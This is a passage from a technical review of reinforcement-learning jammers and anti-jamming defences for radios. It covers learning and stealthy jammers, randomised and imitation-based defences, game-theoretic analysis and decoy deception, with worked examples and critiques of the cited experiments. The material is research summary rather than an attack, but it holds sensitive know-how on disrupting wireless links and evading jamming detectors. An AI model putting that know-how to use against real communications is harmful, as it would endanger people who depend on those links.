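| Switches abruptly between two channels | 65.1 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 82.4 | 93.2 |

The greedy jammer repeats whichever action has earned the highest average reward so far. The random jammer beats the single-channel learner in every row. It must have covered several channels at once, because a random transmitter jamming one of five channels at a time could hit the sender in only a fifth of slots. The fairest comparison is between the last two columns, because those jammers had the same total power. Splitting the job among several learners raised the success rate by 7 to 11 percentage points.

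When Dong and colleagues made the channel strengths fluctuate at random, success rates changed by less than one point. The senders never learned, however, so the experiment shows how well a group of jammers can learn fixed behavior, but not whether the group could keep up with a radio that adapts. Later work has also applied multi-agent learning to defense. In *Coordinated Anti-Jamming Resilience in Swarm Networks via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a group of transmitters learns to coordinate channels and power against reactive jammers.

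### Jammers of 2025 and 2026

Recent designs vary in how much the jammer learns. *Deep Q-Network Based Resilient Drone Communication* (2026) sets its learning radio against a first-order Markov jammer, which predicts the next channel using only the current one. The paper also describes an earlier jammer that used *proximal policy optimization*, a reinforcement learning method, to choose channel, timing, transmission rate and power together.

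Other work has added the risk of detection, which the jammers of 2020 to 2022 could ignore. Aissou, Chou and Kim (2026), in *Co-Evolving Zero-Day Jamming*, simulate a link on 64 channels whose receiver runs a jamming detector. If the detector raises an alarm, sender and receiver move to another channel, and the jammer has to spend time finding them again. The jammer cannot see the alarm. It listens for the sender's signal on the channel it is attacking, and if the signal has disappeared, it infers that the detector caught it. Its reward for a frame of 100 slots is

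R = (1 − A) − ζ g

where A is the share of packets that the receiver acknowledged, g is 1 if the jammer infers that it was detected and 0 if not, and ζ sets the cost of detection. With ζ = 1, a frame in which 80% of packets fail is worth 0.8 to an undetected jammer and −0.2 to a detected one.

This jammer uses tabular Q-learning. In the simulation it chooses among eight combinations of power and waveform, so it mainly learns how aggressively to jam. Aissou and colleagues compared it with a random jammer, a "super-reactive" jammer, and a contextual bandit, which learns the immediate reward of each action without planning ahead. Their jammer disrupted the link most and triggered the fewest inferred detections. It caused an outage more than 80% of the time when the sender's signal was at least 15 decibels (about 32 times) above the noise. They report gains over the bandit of 33% in effectiveness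 and 67% in stealth.

The same paper introduces a detector that learns to recognise unfamiliar jamming strategies. Against this detector, the jammer's average reward was negative at every signal strength tested. The sign depends on ζ, so the negative reward means only that the penalty for detection outweighed the disruption at the chosen setting, not that the link worked well. The victim in this experiment was not a learning agent, since the link changed channel when the alarm went off.

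The jammer in *Cooperative Mitigation against Learning-Based Reactive Jammers* (2026) jams one known frequency and watches the other bands for signs that the victim has used a countermeasure to escape. It uses statistical tests and trained classifiers to detect changes in the energy it receives. It learns to recognise these changes from data, without a reward to maximise.

*Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Access in Cognitive IoT Networks* (Abdolkhani and Hamouda, 2025) again studies a contest between two learning agents. The victim is a battery-powered secondary user. In each slot, it either harvests energy from radio signals or transmits on one of five channels at a power level it chooses. The jammer picks one channel to block, and its reward is minus the user's data rate. This jammer is much better informed than the earlier jammers because it observes the full state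 of the simulated system, including the primary users' activity.

The user achieved a lower data rate against this jammer than against one that chose channels at random. Yet once the user had learned, only about 2.5% of its transmissions were on the jammed channel, compared with the 20% expected if it had chosen among the five channels at random. Abdolkhani and Hamouda write that users do not know in advance which channels the jammer will attack, but the state on which the user bases its decision includes an indicator of the jammer's activity in the same slot. If the user sees that indicator before it chooses, it can avoid the jammer without predicting it, which may explain the low figure. The 2.5% is therefore weak evidence that a learning radio can escape a learning jammer by itself.

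## How can a radio keep a learning jammer from predicting it?

A learning jammer works by predicting which channel the radio will use next. Continued learning can change the radio's behavior, but it didn't protect the victims in two experiments. The 16-channel victim kept learning and still averaged only 14% accuracy under attack. In the 2021 power-control experiment, retraining eventually made the victims stop transmitting almost entirely.

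### How retraining can silence the radio

Wang, Gursoy and Velipasalar had a central unit retrain the network of the two jammed links, starting 50,000 slots after the attack began. The sum rate swung up and down, then collapsed after slot 600,000 in one run and at slot 1,550,000 in another. The timing depends on the network's random starting weights. After the collapse, the network chose "no transmission" much more often than it chose to transmit.

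The shared reward helps to explain this, because a silent link still gets credit for the data that the other one sends. The jammer blocks two of the four channels, signals may be weak on the remaining two, and the links interfere with each other if they choose the same one. Suppose every signal arrives ten times as strong as the noise. Two links that share a clean channel then achieve a total rate of about 1.9, but if one stays silent, the other achieves 3.5 alone. Using both clean channels would give 6.9, but the links cannot reliably find them while the jammer keeps moving, so silence often earns a good reward. Since both links run copies of one network, a preference for silence that helps when only one link follows it can silence both.

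The central unit cannot simply stop retraining either, because the jammer would then catch up with the frozen network.

### Randomising over ranked channels

Wang, Zhong and colleagues devised three defences for the 16-channel radio in 2020, which also appear in the journal version of their paper, *Resilient Dynamic Channel Access via Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). A radio has to depart from its policy to become unpredictable, but it relies on that policy to find good channels. Departures large enough to give much protection also put the radio on bad channels.

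The simplest of the three defences makes the choice of channel random. The radio ranks the channels by the actor's scores and picks the one at rank k with a fixed probability p(k), which is smaller for lower-ranked channels. The radio could therefore use any of several channels, even when the actor is almost certain which is best, and this makes its choice harder for the jammer to predict.

Fixed probabilities take no account of how well the radio is doing, so the researchers added *proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control*. Engineers use PID controllers to hold a quantity, such as the temperature of a furnace, near a target. The controller computes a correction

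u = K_P e + K_I ∫ e dt + K_D de/dt

from the present error e, the error accumulated so far and the rate at which the error is changing. The radio's version uses its recent accuracy instead of an error. The weight for the channel at rank k is

w(k) = p(k) + K_P(k) A₁₀ + K_I(k) A₂₀₀ + K_D(k) (A₂₀₀ − B₂₀₀)

where A₁₀ and A₂₀₀ are the radio's accuracy summed over the last 10 and the last 200 slots, and B₂₀₀ is the sum over the 200 slots before those. The radio sets negative weights to zero and scales the rest so that they add up to 1. The three K values increase with k, so high accuracy shifts probability towards the channels that the actor ranks low.

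In a constructed example, three channels have p = 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the correction adds 0, 0.2 and 0.4 times the current accuracy. At 10% accuracy, the radio picks the channels with probabilities of about 57%, 30% and 13%. At 90% accuracy, the probabilities are about 39%, 31% and 30%.

The radio thus deliberately performs worse when it has been doing well. The jammer alternates between attacking and listening, so unusually high accuracy suggests that the jammer has paused to study the radio. The radio should be hardest to predict during these pauses. When accuracy is low, it goes back to favouring its best channels.

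### Practising against an imitation jammer

Constant randomisation wastes good slots when the jammer is not about to hit. In the imitation defence, the radio tries to randomise only when needed. It trains a second actor-critic agent to predict the radio's own channel choices, as the jammer does. The radio does not need to see the jammer's actions for this, because it already has a record of its own transmissions. The second agent earns +1 for predicting the channel the radio uses and −1 for predicting any other.

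In each slot the radio compares its top-ranked channel with the imitation's choice. If they differ, it uses the top channel as usual. If they match, it expects a hit and draws a channel at random:

P(rank k) = 1 for k = 1 and 0 otherwise, if the imitation does not choose rank 1

P(rank k) = p(k), if the imitation chooses rank 1

Here p(1) is generally below one half, and the remaining probabilities decrease from p(2) onward. The jammer could also learn the simpler rule of always moving to the second-ranked channel.

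The defence relies on *transferability*, the tendency of networks trained for the same task to behave alike. Wang, Zhong and colleagues assume that the real jammer is also an actor-critic agent, though its network and rewards may differ from the imitation's. If the real jammer predicts the radio's choices well, the imitation should too, and the radio then scatters its choices, leaving the jammer only those to learn from. The radio can follow its normal policy with little interruption when the jammer predicts badly.

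### Switching between two policies

The third defence gives the radio two policies that move between channels in different ways, so a jammer that has learned one knows little about the other. Both policies can succeed because two channels are good in every slot. If only one channel were good in each slot and the pattern were perfectly regular, every successful policy would have to make the same moves.

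To compare policies, Wang, Zhong and colleagues count successful transitions. The entry M_τ[a, b] of a *transition matrix* is the number of times that a policy succeeded on channel a and then, τ slots later, succeeded on channel b. The correlation between policies 1 and 2 is

R(τ) = Σ M₁,τ[a, b] M₂,τ[a, b] / ( Σ M₁,τ[a, b] × Σ M₂,τ[a, b] )

with each sum taken over all pairs of channels. If a policy uses 16 transitions equally often, its correlation with an identical policy is 1/16. Its correlation with a policy that shares none of those transitions is 0. The researchers call two policies *orthogonal* when the correlation is negligible.

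Training starts from two copies of the original victim and alternates between them. While policy 1 trains, it explores in 90% of slots, and its random choices favour transitions that are rare in policy 2. If policy 1 was on channel a some τ slots ago, channel b gets a weight proportional to

1 / ( M₂,τ[a, b] + 1 )

So if policy 2 has moved from channel 3 to channel 4 99 times and never from channel 3 to channel 7, channel 7 gets 100 times the weight of channel 4. The full rule combines these weights over several values of τ. Recent slots count for more, and a success on channel a counts three times as much as a failure, with the opposite sign. After each round, policy 1 runs briefly without exploration so that the researchers can record its transitions, and then policy 2 trains the same way.

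Two policies can have low correlation because they use separate sets of channels and so share no transitions. A jammer could then learn both at once, since it could predict the next move from the current channel, which would belong to only one policy. The researchers therefore added a term that draws each policy towards channels on which the other has succeeded.

The finished policies differ as intended. Policy 1 tends to move to neighbouring channels, while policy 2 mostly skips them. Without an attack, policy 1 picks a good channel 80.5% of the time and policy 2 71.5%, compared with about 95% for the original policy when it is not exploring. The radio should therefore keep using its original policy until an attack begins. During an attack, it checks its accuracy every 2,000 slots and loads the other policy if accuracy is below a threshold such as 40%.

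### How well the three defences worked

All three faced the jammer at full power, with no limit on how often it could transmit. The attack began at slot 2,000 and the defence at slot 2,400.

| Defence | What it assumes | Extra training before the attack | Average accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 14% |
| PID-adjusted randomisation | Nothing about the jammer, but the radio can tell whether a jammed channel was good | None | 39% |
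| PID-adjusted randomisation without that feedback | Nothing about the jammer | None | About 30% |
| Imitation | The jammer is an actor-critic agent | An imitation jammer | About 90% |
| Two orthogonal policies | Nothing about the jammer | Both policies | About 52% |

The second row assumes that the radio knows whether a jammed channel was good before the attack. If it was, the radio can score the failure as +0.5 instead of −1 and keep returning to good channels. But a real radio normally can't tell from a failed packet whether the channel would have worked without the jammer, so 30% is probably the more realistic figure.

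The imitation defence recovered nearly all the lost accuracy without needing an exact copy of the jammer. On average, the imitation chose the same channel as the real jammer 82% of the time. Changing the number of layers and neurons in the imitation's network did not affect performance, and changing its reward altered the final accuracy by less than 2%.

Even so, a much simpler jammer could do better against this defence. A jammer that knew the order of the good channels and attacked one of the two at random in each slot would hit half of the transmissions that would otherwise succeed. This would keep the radio's accuracy below 50% whatever the radio did. The 90% therefore measures how badly the defence confused one particular jammer, and it could not confuse a jammer that ignores the radio's behaviour. In *Jamming Defense Against a Resource-Replenishing Adversary in Multi-channel Wireless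 Systems*, Wang, Sheng and colleagues reach a related result for a different jamming game, where the worst possible opponent can be one that makes independent random choices.

The learning jammer also had little chance to prepare for the defence, because it trained for 200,000 slots against the undefended radio and faced the defence only after its attack had started. No experiment tested a jammer trained from the start against a defended radio.

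### Jamming or a new channel pattern?

These tests treat any sudden loss of accuracy as an attack. If the channel pattern has changed instead, the radio needs to retrain on the new pattern without a defence disturbing its choices. Wang, Zhong and colleagues found that the two orthogonal policies can help distinguish an attack from a change in the channel pattern.

Shuffling the order of the 16 channels simulated a change of environment. With the two-policy defence running, accuracy immediately dropped almost to zero, whereas under jamming it fluctuated around 55% and stayed above 20%. This is probably because both policies were built for the old order, so neither works after the shuffle. A jammer leaves the order intact and can block only one channel at a time. Near-zero accuracy is below the 12.5% expected from random choice, so the old policies were consistently picking the wrong channels.

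The imitation defence cannot make this distinction, because accuracy climbed back towards 90% in both cases. After the shuffle, it also recovered more slowly and less steadily than an undefended radio, since the imitation jammer kept interfering with the radio's choices. Starting this defence by mistake therefore has a cost. The researchers propose the following sequence:

1. When accuracy drops, the radio switches to the two orthogonal policies.
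2. If accuracy partly recovers and fluctuates, the radio concludes that a jammer is at work and changes to the imitation defence.
3. If accuracy does not recover, the radio concludes that the environment has changed and retrains without a defence.

In the demonstration, the radio used the orthogonal policies, the weaker of the two defences, from slot 2,000 until slot 10,000, when it switched to the imitation defence.

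The test separates two extreme cases, a complete reshuffle and a jammer that follows the policies imperfectly. A milder change, such as new interference on three of the channels, would leave most of the order intact and could look like jamming. Conversely, a jammer that had learned both policies could drive accuracy so close to zero that the radio would classify the attack as a change in the environment and retrain with no defence.

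### Rotating eight saved models

The two-policy idea does not carry over directly to the 2021 experiment, because signal strengths there drift over time and policies trained to be different might not all find good channels. Wang, Gursoy and Velipasalar instead used the networks that retraining had already produced. The central unit's policy kept changing as it retrained under attack, and the unit saved 72 versions over 1,450,000 slots, about one every 20,000.

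For each interval n, the unit counts M_n(a, b, r), the number of times that a link moved from channel a to channel b after a slot with a sum rate between r and r + 1. The correlation between two intervals is

C(m, n) = Σ M_m(a, b, r) M_n(a, b, r)

summed over all channels and rate bands. Unlike the 2020 measure, it also counts moves that followed poor results. The researchers chose the eight models with the lowest correlations from the first 65 intervals, since the last few already showed signs of collapse.

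The central unit sends all eight models to both links, which load them in turn and keep learning from local information. A full rotation takes 720,000 slots, so each model runs for 90,000. Restarting from saved weights prevents any model from retraining long enough to collapse.

With this rotation, the average sum rate rose above 5, compared with less than 1.5 under attack without a defence and 8.4 with no attack. The learning jammer now reduced the rate less than a jammer that picks its channels at random. The sum rate surged only at about slot 2,400,000, early in the second rotation. In one run, the jammer's network collapsed at slot 2,000,000 and the jammer hardly ever hit the victims afterwards, which the researchers attribute to unlucky starting weights.

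The defence makes no assumption about the jammer's policy, but it needs a long attack to learn from. The central unit collects models while the links are jammed for 1,450,000 slots, nearly three times as many as their original training took. A short attack may end before the collection is ready.

It is also unclear why the jammer could not keep up. It originally needed only 20,000 slots to learn its victims' behaviour, and each saved model runs for more than four times as long. But when the rotation began, the jammer had only a 10% probability of exploring and a 2.5% probability of listening. A jammer that explored and listened more whenever its hits became rare might relearn each model in time. It could also store a separate policy for each of the eight models. The 2021 paper tests neither possibility.

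### Attackers that adapt

Later work continues the imitation idea under the name *opponent modelling*. *Know Thy Enemy* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) models an intelligent jammer to exploit its weaknesses, rather than using the strategy that is safest against the best possible jammer. According to *Fast Adaptive Anti-Jamming Channel Access via Deep Q Learning* (Zhang, Wu and Hu, 2025), this method infers the jammer's strategy through imitation learning and requires the user to see the jammer's actions. That is a stronger requirement than in the 2020 defence, where the imitation learns from the radio's own choices.

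Zhang and colleagues replace the jammer's actions with a forecast of the spectrum. Their simulated user has ten channels and faces two jammers at once. One sweeps the band in a fixed pattern, and the other is a learning agent that blocks three neighbouring channels. The receiver senses the whole band every millisecond and trains a network to predict how much power each channel will carry during the next 10 milliseconds. It then picks the channel a with the highest value of

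Q(a) / 10^(c(a)/10)

where Q(a) is the Q value from ordinary deep Q-learning and c(a) is the predicted power in decibels. A forecast 10 decibels higher divides a channel's score by another factor of ten. The network trains on only the latest 256 examples, because older ones describe a jammer that has since changed.

This method performed about as well as opponent modelling, needed up to 70% fewer training episodes, and achieved about 10% more throughput than an ordinary deep Q-network. But in that comparison the jammer updated its policy only once for every ten updates by the user. When Zhang and colleagues varied the ratio, throughput was about 95% of the maximum against a jammer that never updated and 70% against one that updated as often as the user. The defence thus loses much of its advantage when the jammer learns at the same speed, although it still does well above the safest strategy.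 The method also needs a receiver that can monitor the whole band, which rules out the 16-channel radio of 2020 because it senses only one channel per slot.

Unpredictability helps less against a reactive jammer, which can wait until it detects a transmission before jamming it. Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2025), in *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning*, study a jammer that changes its channels and the signal level at which it responds. Their radio learns to adjust its channel, power and modulation (the way it encodes data in the signal). In simulation, it maintained high data rates as the jammer's policy changed. Unlike choosing a channel at random, lowering power may keep a transmission below the jammer's detection level.

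In all these experiments the jammer responds to the victim's actions, but nobody designed it to defeat a known defence. *PyJama* (2024) describes a jammer trained to do that against a simulated multi-antenna receiver, which had no reinforcement learning agent. The receiver's anti-jamming method measures the jammer's signal alone at moments when the legitimate users are silent. The jammer learned to stay silent at exactly those moments. A jammer could similarly evade any defence that uses a fixed, recognisable test, including the check that separates jamming from a change of environment.

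Another approach seeks mathematical guarantees on the defender's losses. In *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization*, Liu, Pu and colleagues (2026) develop two algorithms for a radar that changes frequency to escape a jammer that records its pulses and plays them back. They prove bounds on *regret*, the defender's total loss minus the loss it would have had under the best fixed strategy chosen in hindsight. In simulations, the algorithms adapted faster than reinforcement learning and resisted jamming better. Both exploit the structure of this type of jammer, so the results do not transfer directly to a jammer that predicts a radio's channels.

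## What happens when the radio and the jammer both adapt?

Learning is a strong defence against a jammer that follows a fixed pattern, because the radio can learn the pattern. Zhang and colleagues tested this in their ten-channel simulation by switching off the learning jammer and leaving only the fixed-pattern one. A radio that hopped in a pseudo-random order achieved about 65% of the maximum throughput, and an ordinary deep reinforcement learning agent achieved 97%. Their agent, which also forecasts the spectrum, came close to 100% and needed about 80% fewer training episodes. The problem is harder when the jammer responds to the radio, and harder still when the jammer learns.

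### When a transmission changes the jammer's next move

Against a reactive jammer, the radio's choice in one slot can affect what happens in the next. Sagduyu and colleagues argue that most earlier studies in effect treat each slot as a separate problem, and that policies trained this way fail once a jammer adapts to the transmitter.

Their own jammer transmits when the signal it receives is above a threshold. It raises the threshold to 0.4 after a slot in which it jammed, to save energy, and lowers it to 0.2 after a slot in which it stayed silent, to detect weaker signals. The radio can transmit at any power up to 1. It isn't given the thresholds, and its only feedback is whether the jammer hit its last transmission.

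In principle, the radio could gain by sacrificing a slot, but only if the higher threshold were far enough above the lower one. Suppose the thresholds are 0.2 and 0.4, the radio's signal reaches both the jammer and the receiver at full strength, and the receiver's noise is 0.1. By staying just below the lower threshold, the radio gets log₂(1 + 0.2/0.1), or about 1.6 bits per second per hertz, in every slot. If it instead transmits loudly, loses that slot, and then transmits just below the higher threshold, it gets log₂(1 + 0.4/0.1), or about 2.3, in every second slot, an average of only about 1.2. The sacrifice would raise the average only if the higher threshold were above 0.8. Even then, a radio that looked only one slot ahead would never find this plan, because it would never accept the lost slot.

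This calculation, which the paper does not make, weakens the paper's case a little. At the thresholds tested, and with a jammer that measures power exactly, looking one slot ahead works as well as planning. The experiments also compare the learning radio only with transmitters whose power and modulation never change, so they do not show that planning made the difference. The advantage over those transmitters was large:

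| What the learning radio controls | Learning radio | Fixed transmitter |
|---|---|---|
| Power, on one channel | 1.83 | 0.02 |
| Power and modulation, on one channel | 1.85 | 0.60 |
| Power, modulation and choice of two channels | 2.19 | 1.11 |

The numbers are average rewards per slot, in bits per second per hertz. They are the paper's totals divided by its 20,000 training episodes. The first row measures the link's theoretical capacity, and the other two measure its throughput without error correction. In the third row, the fixed transmitter changes channel periodically.

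The strength of the radio's signal at the jammer changed every 5,000 episodes. Each time it rose, jamming surged, and the radio soon learned to lower its power. A noisier detector made the jammer harder to avoid, probably because it left no useful power level completely safe. With the noisiest detector, the average in the first row fell to 1.56.

### A drone against a jammer that counts

*Deep Q-Network Based Resilient Drone Communication* simulates a drone that hops among 16 channels. The jammer counts the drone's past moves between channels and blocks the channel it has most often moved to from its current one. The drone's agent receives a reward of −2 for a jammed slot and about +1 for a clean one, with a small bonus for using the channels evenly. The drone avoided the jammer in 96.29% of slots when the jamming was 1.2 times as strong as the signal, and in 97.27% when it was half as strong.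 The paper concludes that the agent learned to hop almost uniformly at random, so the jammer could not predict its next channel.

The figures do not fit that explanation. A jammer that blocks one channel hits a uniformly random hopper in one slot out of 16, which leaves a success rate of 93.75%. The paper's training table suggests an even larger gap from random hopping, because its success rates appear to be cumulative from the start of training. If so, the jammer had hit the drone 42 times after 600 slots (93.00% success) and 44 times after 1,400 slots (96.86%). That is two hits in 800 slots, compared with about 50 expected under random hopping.

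A radio can use every channel equally often and still be predictable, for example by visiting the channels in numerical order. The drone's agent more likely learned to avoid the jammer's predictions, which change slowly because they are based on the whole history. The paper also gives a second description of its jammer, in which it moves to the drone's previous channel with probability 0.8. A drone could beat that rule by never staying on the same channel. Under either description, the result shows how well the agent exploited one rule.

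### The contest as a game

Researchers use game theory to work out what a radio can achieve against any jammer. A *Markov game* extends the Markov decision process to two players. In each state s, the radio and the jammer simultaneously choose actions a and b, respectively. Together, these actions determine the rewards and the probabilities of the next state. The game is *zero-sum* if the jammer's reward is always the negative of the radio's.

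Zhang and colleagues model the contest between the radio and the jammer as a Markov game. The players have opposing goals, but the game is not exactly zero-sum because their rewards are defined differently. The radio's reward is its lowest SINR during a hop, while the jammer receives +1 if the transmission fails and −1 if it succeeds.

A *pure strategy* always takes the same action in a given situation, and a *mixed strategy* gives each action a probability. A *best response* is the policy that earns the most against a given opponent. In a *Nash equilibrium*, each side's policy is a best response to the other's. For a zero-sum game, the radio's equilibrium reward is

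v = max_π min_μ R(π, μ) = min_μ max_π R(π, μ)

where π is the radio's policy, μ is the jammer's, and R is the discounted reward that the radio can expect. The number v is the *value* of the game. A radio that plays its equilibrium policy earns at least v whatever the jammer does, and a jammer that plays its own equilibrium policy holds every radio to at most v.

### Two good channels and one jammer

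The value is easy to calculate for a simplified version of the 16-channel contest. This example is constructed and does not come from any of the papers. Suppose both sides know which two channels will be good in the next slot, and the jammer can block one. The radio uses the first channel with probability x, and the jammer blocks it with probability y. Otherwise each side picks the second channel. The radio then succeeds with probability

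V = x(1 − y) + (1 − x)y

If either the jammer or the radio tosses a fair coin (y = ½ for the jammer), V is ½ whatever the other does, so the value is 50%. The other 14 channels do not help, because they are bad.

In the 2020 experiment, the pattern of good channels advanced with probability 0.95. If each of the two predicted channels is good with that probability and all others are nearly always bad, the value is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475.

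The imitation defence's 90% is nearly twice this value, so it depends on the mistakes of one particular jammer and is not guaranteed against a best response. The 52% for the two orthogonal policies is slightly above the value, so it also depends on the jammer's mistakes. Without a defence, the radio's 14% was far below the value, so the jammer was exploiting the radio. A jammer that still has to discover the channel pattern is weaker than the one in this calculation, and a radio might achieve more than 47.5% against it.

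The same reasoning helps explain the results of Zhang and colleagues. Their sweeping jammer predictably covers about a third of the band during each hop. Their learning jammer blocks three neighbouring channels at once, but the radio can always find three channels outside the sweep that are spaced so that the learning jammer can hit at most one of them. If the radio chose among these three at random, it would succeed about 67% of the time, ignoring fading. Their agent's throughput was close to this, at about 70%, when the jammer updated as often as the agent did. It reached 95% in another test mostly because the jammer had stopped learning.

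Zhang and colleagues report that even the 70% is much better than equilibrium play achieves. But they estimated the equilibrium by training a neural network, and the training may not have reached the true equilibrium.

### Who moves first

In a *Stackelberg game*, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the follower sees it before responding. The leader can do worse if its commitment reveals too much. In the two-channel example, a radio that announces its channel always fails, but one that announces only that it will toss a fair coin still succeeds half the time, because the jammer learns the probabilities but not the outcome. *Static and dynamic jamming games over wireless channels with mobile strategic players* (2023) proves a similar result for players that choose positions. When the legitimate player leads, it keeps its Nash result only if it may use a mixed strategy, whereas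 the jammer loses nothing by revealing its position.

A reactive jammer is a natural follower because it waits for a transmission before jamming. *Defeating jamming with the power of silence* (2014) shows that a node attacked by such a jammer can do at least as well by leading as it would in the Nash equilibrium. But the node must know the jammer's payoffs exactly to predict the jammer's response to each of its moves.

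Newer designs use the same principle. In *Uncertainty-Aware Jamming Mitigation with Active RIS* (2026), the legitimate side chooses its transmission settings together with those of a reconfigurable intelligent surface, a panel that redirects radio signals. In making these choices, the legitimate side accounts for the jammer's best response. This works well when the jammer has exactly one best response to each choice. To help establish that there is only one, the paper shows that the jammer's payoff is a concave function of its power.

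The jammer can also be the leader. In *Stackelberg Game Approaches for Anti-jamming Defence in Wireless Networks* (2018), the order of play depends on the scenario, and *Game-theoretic Learning Anti-jamming Approaches in Wireless Networks* (2022) describes a game in which a jammer leads and several users follow. Dong and colleagues object to earlier zero-sum and Stackelberg defences because deriving the best strategy requires the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, which a real radio usually doesn't know.

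### Why two learners may never settle

Reinforcement learning does not need those probabilities, but two agents that learn separately may not reach the equilibrium. Ordinary Q-learning relies on an action in a given situation always leading to the same range of results, but an opponent that is also learning changes those results. Dong and colleagues met this problem even among jammers on the same side, because each jammer's learning changed the conditions for the others.

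In the two-channel example, a radio that rates the first channel highest will use it until the jammer finds it there. The radio then moves to the second channel, the jammer follows, and the radio returns to the first. A Q-learner that always takes its top-rated action cannot represent the equilibrium, which requires choosing between the two channels at random with equal probability.

An actor-critic agent can represent it, but may still fail to reach it. Suppose the radio keeps adjusting x in the direction that raises V, while the jammer adjusts y in the direction that lowers it:

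dx/dt = 1 − 2y,  dy/dt = 2x − 1

The solutions are circles around the equilibrium, x = y = ½. If the jammer favours the first channel, the radio shifts towards the second, the jammer follows, and the process repeats without bringing them closer to the equilibrium. When they learn in steps of size α instead of continuously, each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + 4α², so they spiral outwards until one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1. Over a full circle, the radio still succeeds half the time, but at any moment one side may be well ahead.

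This model is much simpler than a pair of neural networks with memory and exploration, and it shows only that cycling is possible. The sum rate in the 2021 power-control experiment also swung up and down while both sides were learning, but the experiment doesn't show why.

A radio and a jammer that both adapt can reach an equilibrium instead of cycling. *Anti-Jamming Games in Multi-Band Wireless Ad Hoc Networks* (2021) analyses an arms race by working out the best hopping policy at each stage. The race reaches an equilibrium after a few rounds, with a jammer that sweeps the channels in a fixed order. The paper also finds equilibria with unpredictable jammers under some conditions. But these are mathematical solutions, and two agents learning from limited experience might not find them.

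### Modelling the opponent

Equilibrium play is safe, but it doesn't exploit a weak opponent's mistakes. In the two-channel example, a radio that chooses its channel by coin toss succeeds only half the time, even if the jammer always blocks the first channel. A radio that had learned the jammer's habit would use the second channel and succeed every time. This is the main argument for opponent modelling.

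The radar study by Liu and colleagues shows how much a good model can save, and what it has to assume. Their radar divides each pulse into four parts and sends each part on one of three frequencies, which gives 81 possible actions. After every pulse it works out which frequencies the jammer used. It can then calculate what every action would have cost, including those it did not take, and update their probabilities by

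x_new(a) ∝ x(a) e^(−η ℓ(a))

where ℓ(a) is the cost of action a, between 0 and 1, and η sets the size of the step. Costly actions quickly become less likely.

Their first algorithm uses the loss against the jammer's latest action and assumes nothing about the jammer's strategy. Over N pulses, the algorithm's regret compared with the best fixed strategy is at most about 2√(N ln 81), if measurement error is small. The average regret per pulse therefore shrinks towards zero as N grows, so in a repeated zero-sum game the radar's long-run average loss is no worse than the equilibrium value.

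The second algorithm assumes that the jammer applies a fixed rule to the last few pulses. It counts how the jammer has responded to each recent history and learns a separate strategy for each one. The number of pulses needed to hold the SINR at 3 decibels shows the benefit:

| Jammer | Deep Q-network | First algorithm | Second algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same probabilities in every pulse | 40,000 | 1,500 | 8 |
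| Deterministic rule based on the last two pulses | 200,000 | Not reached | 1,200 |
| Partly random rule based on the last two pulses | 1.2 million | Not reached | 2,200 |

These savings depend on the jammer keeping to its rule. If the rule changes, the old counts no longer describe the jammer's behavior. The mathematical guarantee is also much weaker than the simulated performance. For the second algorithm, the bound on regret is about 2√(N H ln 81), where H is the number of possible histories. The radar's own last two pulses can take 81², or 6,561, forms. With that many histories, the bound is larger than the highest possible total loss until N exceeds about 115,000 pulses, so it cannot explain the success after 1,200 or 2,200 pulses.

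The danger is greater if the jammer knows how the radio builds its model. Suppose, in the two-channel example, that the radio tries to exploit the jammer by always using whichever channel has been blocked less often so far, and picks at random when the counts are equal. The jammer knows its own record, so it can predict every choice except the random ones. After each tie, it can block the radio's next choice and make the counts equal again. The radio then succeeds in half of the slots that start with a tie and in none of the others, or 25% overall, whereas picking at random in every slot would have guaranteed 50% on average. The update used by Liu and colleagues reduces this risk because it keeps some randomness in the radar's choices, but it exploits a predictable jammer more slowly than an immediate best response would.

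Jammers face the same problem. Aissou and colleagues point out that a fixed policy amounts to a single jamming strategy, even if its actions vary from frame to frame. A defender may therefore learn to recognise the strategy even if it cannot predict each action.

### Deceiving a reactive jammer

A radio can also use its knowledge of the jammer to steer it. Pourranjbar, Kaddoum and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Deceiving Reactive Jammers in Wireless Networks*, consider a jammer that scans all channels and always attacks the strongest signal. The users put part of their power into a decoy channel and send their data on others. The data gets through as long as the decoy is the strongest signal at the jammer. Sagduyu and colleagues take the opposite approach, with a radio that tries to stay below the jammer's threshold.

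The power each user needs for the decoy falls quickly as more users cooperate. If N users reach the jammer equally well and align their signals so that they add up, their combined decoy is N² times as strong as one user's contribution. Each user then needs to put only 1/(N² + 1) of its power into the decoy, which is half for a single user, a fifth for two and a tenth for three. Choosing a decoy channel that carries well to the jammer reduces the power needed further.

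The users do not know how strongly the jammer receives them, so they use Q-learning to learn which channel to use as a decoy and how to divide their power, with a penalty whenever the jammer is not on the decoy. Pourranjbar and colleagues measure success by the signal power reaching the access point on unjammed channels, as a share of what would be possible without a jammer. A single user with four channels achieved about 60%, and two users with six channels came close to the calculated optimum of just over 80%. The data rate would fall proportionally less than the power, because rate grows only with the logarithm of power. For a signal that would otherwise be ten times as strong as the noise, keeping 60% of the power preserves about 81% of the rate.

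Learning the deception takes time, and the jammer hits data channels in the meantime. For three users who knew their own channel strengths, a method that searched coarsely and then refined the result reached nearly 95% of the optimum within 20,000 slots. Ordinary Q-learning needed three times as long. *DeepFake* (2020) also trains a transmitter to deceive a reactive jammer, without advance information about the jammer. The paper reports that its network design finds the best policy about a thousand times faster than conventional Q-learning methods.

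Pourranjbar and colleagues argue that once the users have found the best division of power, neither side has a reason to change strategy. This holds only if the jammer targets the strongest signal. A jammer that listened for acknowledgements, like the learning jammers of 2020, could discover that attacking the decoy stopped no data. It could then switch to the second-strongest signal, and the users would be spending power on a decoy that no longer protected them.

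## How can false signals and altered measurements mislead the agent?

A radio stays off a channel that appears occupied, so an attacker who falsifies the radio's observations can prevent a transmission without jamming it. The false observation may arrive over the air, in a report from another user, or from a program inside the network that edits stored measurements. Such a program gives the attacker the most precise control, but many of the experiments that use one target classifiers rather than reinforcement learning agents.

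### Imitating the licensed user

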